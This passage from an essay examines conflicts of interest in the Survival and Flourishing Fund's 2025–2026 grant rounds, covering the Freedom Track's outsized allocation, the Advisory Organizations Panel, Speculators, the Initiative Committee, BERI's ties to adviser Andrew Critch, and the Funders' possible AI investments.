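Ovelle Bio received $108,000 of its funding from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, so the panel's average opinion of it was fairly high despite the objections.

A Recommender could use a disendorsement to signal suspected favouritism, but readers couldn't distinguish that from an objection to the work itself. None of the grants to MIRI, Eisenstat, Balsa or Watson's projects has an asterisk. That is mildly reassuring, but colleagues may be reluctant to object publicly to each other's projects, and Recommenders on other tracks may not have known enough to object.

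### Three people and $14 million

SFF had estimated that the Freedom Track would direct $2–4 million in 2025. Its three members directed $13.99 million, or 41% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended. The Fairness Track, which had the same estimate and the same number of members, directed $1.8 million.

SFF noted that Recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions between tracks meant less that year. Applications that had requested the Freedom Track's attention received $11.82 million from all sources combined, so at least $2.2 million of the track's money went to applicants that hadn't. Three Recommenders directed the track's money, whether or not the applicants had requested its attention.

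SFF doesn't explain why the track went so far over its estimate. The most likely reason is that Tallinn thought highly of one or more of its members, in which case the S-Process was working as designed.

The extra money also made a few people's ties matter much more. On average, each Freedom Track member directed $4.66 million, which is more than the whole panel directed through the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Some large grants came almost entirely from the track. PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for new AI safety researchers, got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 that way. One of the three members was anonymous, so outsiders can't check that person's ties. If the members had equal shares, that person directed more than $4.6 million.

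Being known is also a bigger advantage when so few people direct the money. In 2024 Mowshowitz asked himself whether relying on people he trusted created a problem of insiders versus outsiders, and answered "Oh, hell yes." He tried to correct for it, but thought he probably hadn't done enough.

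## The 2026 round: advice from grantees, and the ties of organisers and the Funder

In 2026 the money grew again, and more people had a say in where it went. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects to distribute $63.64 million from the main round, compared with an estimate of $14–28 million. SFF named Tallinn as the only Funder when it invited applications, but the results also list Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. The grants SFF lists total about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz.

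A second Funder probably makes Recommenders less dependent on Tallinn. In SFF's first round, which also had more than one Funder, each Funder could weight the Recommenders differently. If that is still true, a Recommender whom Tallinn distrusts could still direct Moskovitz's money. The two men's grants differ. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got $2.2 million from Tallinn and nothing from Moskovitz, while the research group Dovetail got $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn.

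The list on SFF's home page splits each grant by Funder rather than by track, so it can't be used for the kind of comparison made for MIRI in 2025.

### Asking grantees about other people's grants

In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that helps run the rounds, set up an Advisory Organizations Panel and asked nine organisations for their opinions on 30–35 proposed grants. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and could add comments. SFC invited organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before, so some grantees advised on grants to others.

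Four members let SFC publish their names: the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, the research organisation FAR AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The other five are anonymous.

SFC can decline to facilitate any grant, and is most likely to do so when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefits. The panel's answers helped SFC make that decision but weren't binding. Early messages to Speculators and Recommenders had wrongly described the panel as a body that voted on grants and could veto them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund blames the mistake on confusion inside SFC, for which SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility. The mistake may have affected the round, because a Recommender who expected an applicant to be vetoed had little reason to spend time on it.

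SFC usually tells Speculators and Recommenders how many answers were positive and how many negative. Only SFC's staff and the Funders can see which organisation gave which answer. SFC wants members to speak freely, and a charity might well avoid calling another group's project dangerous if that group could find out. But a Recommender who sees four negative answers can't tell whether they came from neutral experts or from competitors. Members also can't be entirely frank, because two donors who fund at least three of them can read their answers.

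The named members' own grants, including matching pledges, were:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS | $289,000 | $492,000 |
| CAIS Action Fund | $772,000 | not listed |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $875,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | $1,039,000 |
| CHAI | not listed | not listed |

There is little sign that joining the panel brought these organisations more money. Their total fell from $2.76 million to $2.41 million, while the total for the whole round nearly doubled. The five anonymous members may have done better or worse.

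The financial motive for blocking a rival's grant also looks weak. If SFC blocked a $500,000 grant and the money went to all the other applicants in proportion to their 2026 grants, the three funded members would get about $19,000 in total.

Rivalry over ideas is probably a bigger problem. Suppose one member lobbies politicians quietly, and an applicant plans loud protests outside the same politicians' offices. The member may believe the protests would do harm, and may know more about this than anyone on SFC's staff, but it is also competing with the applicant for those politicians' attention. An honest negative answer would look the same as a self-serving one, and the member itself might not know which it was giving. A member could also be too kind to an ally it hopes to work with.

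Abstaining would be an easy way to step aside, but SFC mentions no rule that requires a member with a tie to do so.

SFC still has a good reason to ask. It wants informed advice about grants that might backfire, which organisations working on the same problem are likely to have and Recommenders often lack. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a Main Track Recommender whom a colleague calls Zach complains that most Recommenders had never done the job before and lacked the information that professional grantmakers have. They also had about 200 proposals to read, up from about 120 in 2025, though SFC required them to form opinions on only 50. Mowshowitz complained in 2021 that the S-Process barely distinguished harmful projects from unimpressive ones, and the new panel could help to correct this.

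The choice of FAR AI also looks sensible given its record. In 2025 it received $676,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, more than any other applicant, so Recommenders in general thought well of it.

SFC could keep most of the benefit by asking members to declare their ties to each applicant and leaving answers from anyone with a tie to that applicant out of the counts it passes on. With only 30–35 grants to review, this wouldn't be much work.

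### SFC's power to decline a grant

Elsewhere in the S-Process, an applicant needs only one supporter, and opponents can do little harm. SFC, however, can decline a grant that several Recommenders wanted, so a hostile organisation's advice to SFC matters more than a hostile Recommender's score.

If SFC refuses a grant, Tallinn could presumably still fund the applicant, because SFF leaves Funders free to make grants outside the process. He would have to arrange the grant himself, knowing that SFC thought it too risky.

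Oliver Habryka told Chen that SFF had been "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants it allowed, and that this had held the S-Process back. Habryka was planning a competitor, but Zach, who had just served on the panel, made a related complaint that SFF had tried out confusing eligibility rules, partly to avoid spending a large share of the money on advocacy. SFF still funds some advocacy. PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, received about $1.5 million in 2026.

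SFC doesn't say how many of the 30–35 grants it declined, or which ones. As with the 2021 veto, this hides the decisions outsiders would most want to check. If SFC turned down several rivals of one advisory organisation, nobody could tell from the list of grants that went ahead.

Another Recommender from the 2026 round replied to Zach, agreeing with the post but withholding their main worry. SFF had suggested that they wait to write about it until SFF settled a final policy in September. They didn't say what the worry was, and there is no evidence that it concerned the advisory panel. SFF lets Recommenders publish their own scores, but evidently it may still ask them to wait before criticising the process.

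### Speculators and the Initiative Committee

Several groups of people can help or hinder an application, and SFF has said very little about conflicts of interest for most of them:

| Who | Who chooses them | Known conflict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators | Tallinn or an SFF adviser | Software removes their values when the panel scores their own past grants |
| Recommenders | SFF and the Funder | Declaration, panel vote and recusal, according to one participant in 2021 |
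| Advisory organisations | SFC | None stated |
| Initiative Committee voters | Not stated | None stated |
| Funders | – | None stated |

Speculators are the first to consider applications. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, so an applicant who can't interest a Speculator has almost no chance of being evaluated. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Tallinn had invited him to become a Speculator, with $200,000 to give to charities more or less as he saw fit. By February 2025 the Speculators' combined budget had grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

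A Speculator must notify the others but doesn't need a colleague's approval. Of the roughly 40 Speculators, 18 had let SFF publish their names by then. Five of those 18 were also among the nine named Recommenders in the 2025 round: Soares, Mowshowitz, Watson, Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár. The same person can therefore let an application into a round and later direct money to it.

Some Speculators also run organisations that receive these grants. In 2025 MIRI received $215,000 in Speculation Grants and Lightcone received $150,000, while Soares and Habryka were Speculators. SFF's results don't identify the Speculator behind each grant, so these figures aren't evidence that either man funded his own organisation. But SFF's description of the programme includes no rule against Speculators doing so.

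The budget system discourages favouritism. A Speculator gets nothing back for a grant that the panel considers worthless, so one who kept backing friends' weak projects would eventually run out of money to give. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund tells Speculators that they may spend their whole budget on things the panel is unlikely to value, and the friends would keep the money. CAIS, for example, had $433,911 in Speculation Grants before the 2025 panel recommended only $289,000, and it kept the larger sum, though there is no suggestion of favouritism in its case.

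The Initiative Committee works outside the S-Process. It looks for people and projects to support and doesn't take applications. Tallinn discusses possible grants with two SFF advisers, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and with two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. The 2024 grants listed on SFF's *Initiative Committee* page add up to about $16.6 million, compared with $19.86 million from that year's main round. Because the voters are anonymous, outsiders can't check their ties to the recipients.

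CAIS and its Action Fund received $2.3 million from the committee that year, and Lightcone received $1.92 million. If a panel member in the main round recuses themselves from an applicant's case, the applicant can still get a much larger sum from the committee.

The committee also gave Mowshowitz an "unconditional gift" of $200,000 of Tallinn's money in 2024. He was a Recommender that year and the next, so he was advising a donor who had given him a substantial sum, or was about to. An unconditional gift may be the best kind for preserving independence, because the recipient owes no work in return and can't lose the money by disagreeing. But he could still feel grateful or hope for another gift. SFF deserves some credit for listing the gift, since few outsiders would otherwise know about it.

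### BERI and SFF's advisers

SFF began with money from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that Critch co-founded. BERI had been making grants with Tallinn's donations and wanted to hand that work to others. In 2019 it gave SFF about $2 million, which had also come from Tallinn. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support, helped develop the S-Process, and still advises the fund. He is now BERI's volunteer President.

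BERI is also a grantee. In 2026 SFF recommended $549,000 for BERI's general work, with $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Moskovitz. Another $3.25 million went through BERI to six projects, including $1.6 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab. In 2025 three projects received $1.23 million through BERI, and SFF listed no grant for BERI's general work.

Critch doesn't draw a salary from BERI, and an adviser has no formal vote in the S-Process. He can still influence it informally. He is a Speculator, SFF's advisers help choose other Speculators, and he discusses grants with Tallinn on the Initiative Committee. There is no evidence that he used any of this to help BERI, and the projects it hosts may have won their grants entirely on merit. SFF publishes most of these roles, but it would help if it also explained which decisions Critch stays out of.

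He also has a part-time appointment at CHAI, so one of SFF's advisers works for an organisation that SFC consults for outside advice. CHAI has no grant on the 2025 or 2026 lists, but its staff could still have opinions about groups that do.

The overlap was greater at the start. Critch and Rogstad were two of the six Recommenders in the first round, according to SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). SFF was itself a Funder in that round, contributing $920,000 alongside $1.09 million from Tallinn, and the Funders decided how much weight each Recommender got. So a fund Critch had just established helped decide how much his own scores counted. The Center for Applied Rationality, another charity he had co-founded, received $200,000, of which $150,000 came from SFF. The announcement has no information on recusals, so he may have played no part in that grant.

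Neither adviser was among the nine named Recommenders in 2025. According to SFF's home page, Rogstad is joining an AI safety research fellowship in 2026 at Anthropic, a leading AI company. That tie could matter if the Initiative Committee considers a group that inspects Anthropic's models or campaigns against the company.

### When the donor has the conflict

Tallinn is spending his own money, which is a fair reason to ask less of him than of a Recommender, who would be misusing someone else's by favouring a friend. A donor who favours a friend hasn't cheated anybody, and most people give to causes run by people they know and trust without thinking of it as a conflict of interest.

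The argument weakens once the money is in a charity. SFF has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Donors to this kind of account usually get a tax deduction when they pay in, give up legal ownership, and then suggest where the money should go. American law doesn't let them use the money for their own benefit. Grantees and the public also have an interest in the donor's motives when a few people fund much of a field, particularly one that is supposed to monitor powerful companies.

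Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of money tied up in AI, but gave no figures. Chen worried that donations would dry up if AI companies crashed. The same investments could also create a conflict of interest. If a Funder owns shares in an AI company, a charity that campaigns to halt AI development or finds serious faults in the company's models could make those shares worth much less.

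The 2026 grants don't fit the simplest version of this worry, that funders would use grants to protect their AI shares. Tallinn provided $1,017,000 and Moskovitz $480,000 of the grant to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. But a grantee might still avoid criticising a company that its main donor partly owns, even if nobody asks it to, and that bias would be harder to see.

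Recusal is awkward for a donor, because nobody else has the right to spend the money. The closest equivalent would be for the Funder to accept the Recommenders' result for any applicant whose work affects the Funder's investments. In 2025 SFF let Tallinn make final adjustments to the grants and published only the adjusted amounts. It also puts no limits on conversations between Funders and Recommenders outside the process, so a Recommender who had recused themselves from a friend's application could still recommend it to Tallinn in conversation. If SFF published the amounts before and after the final adjustments, outsiders could at least see which applicants had gained or lost money at that stage.
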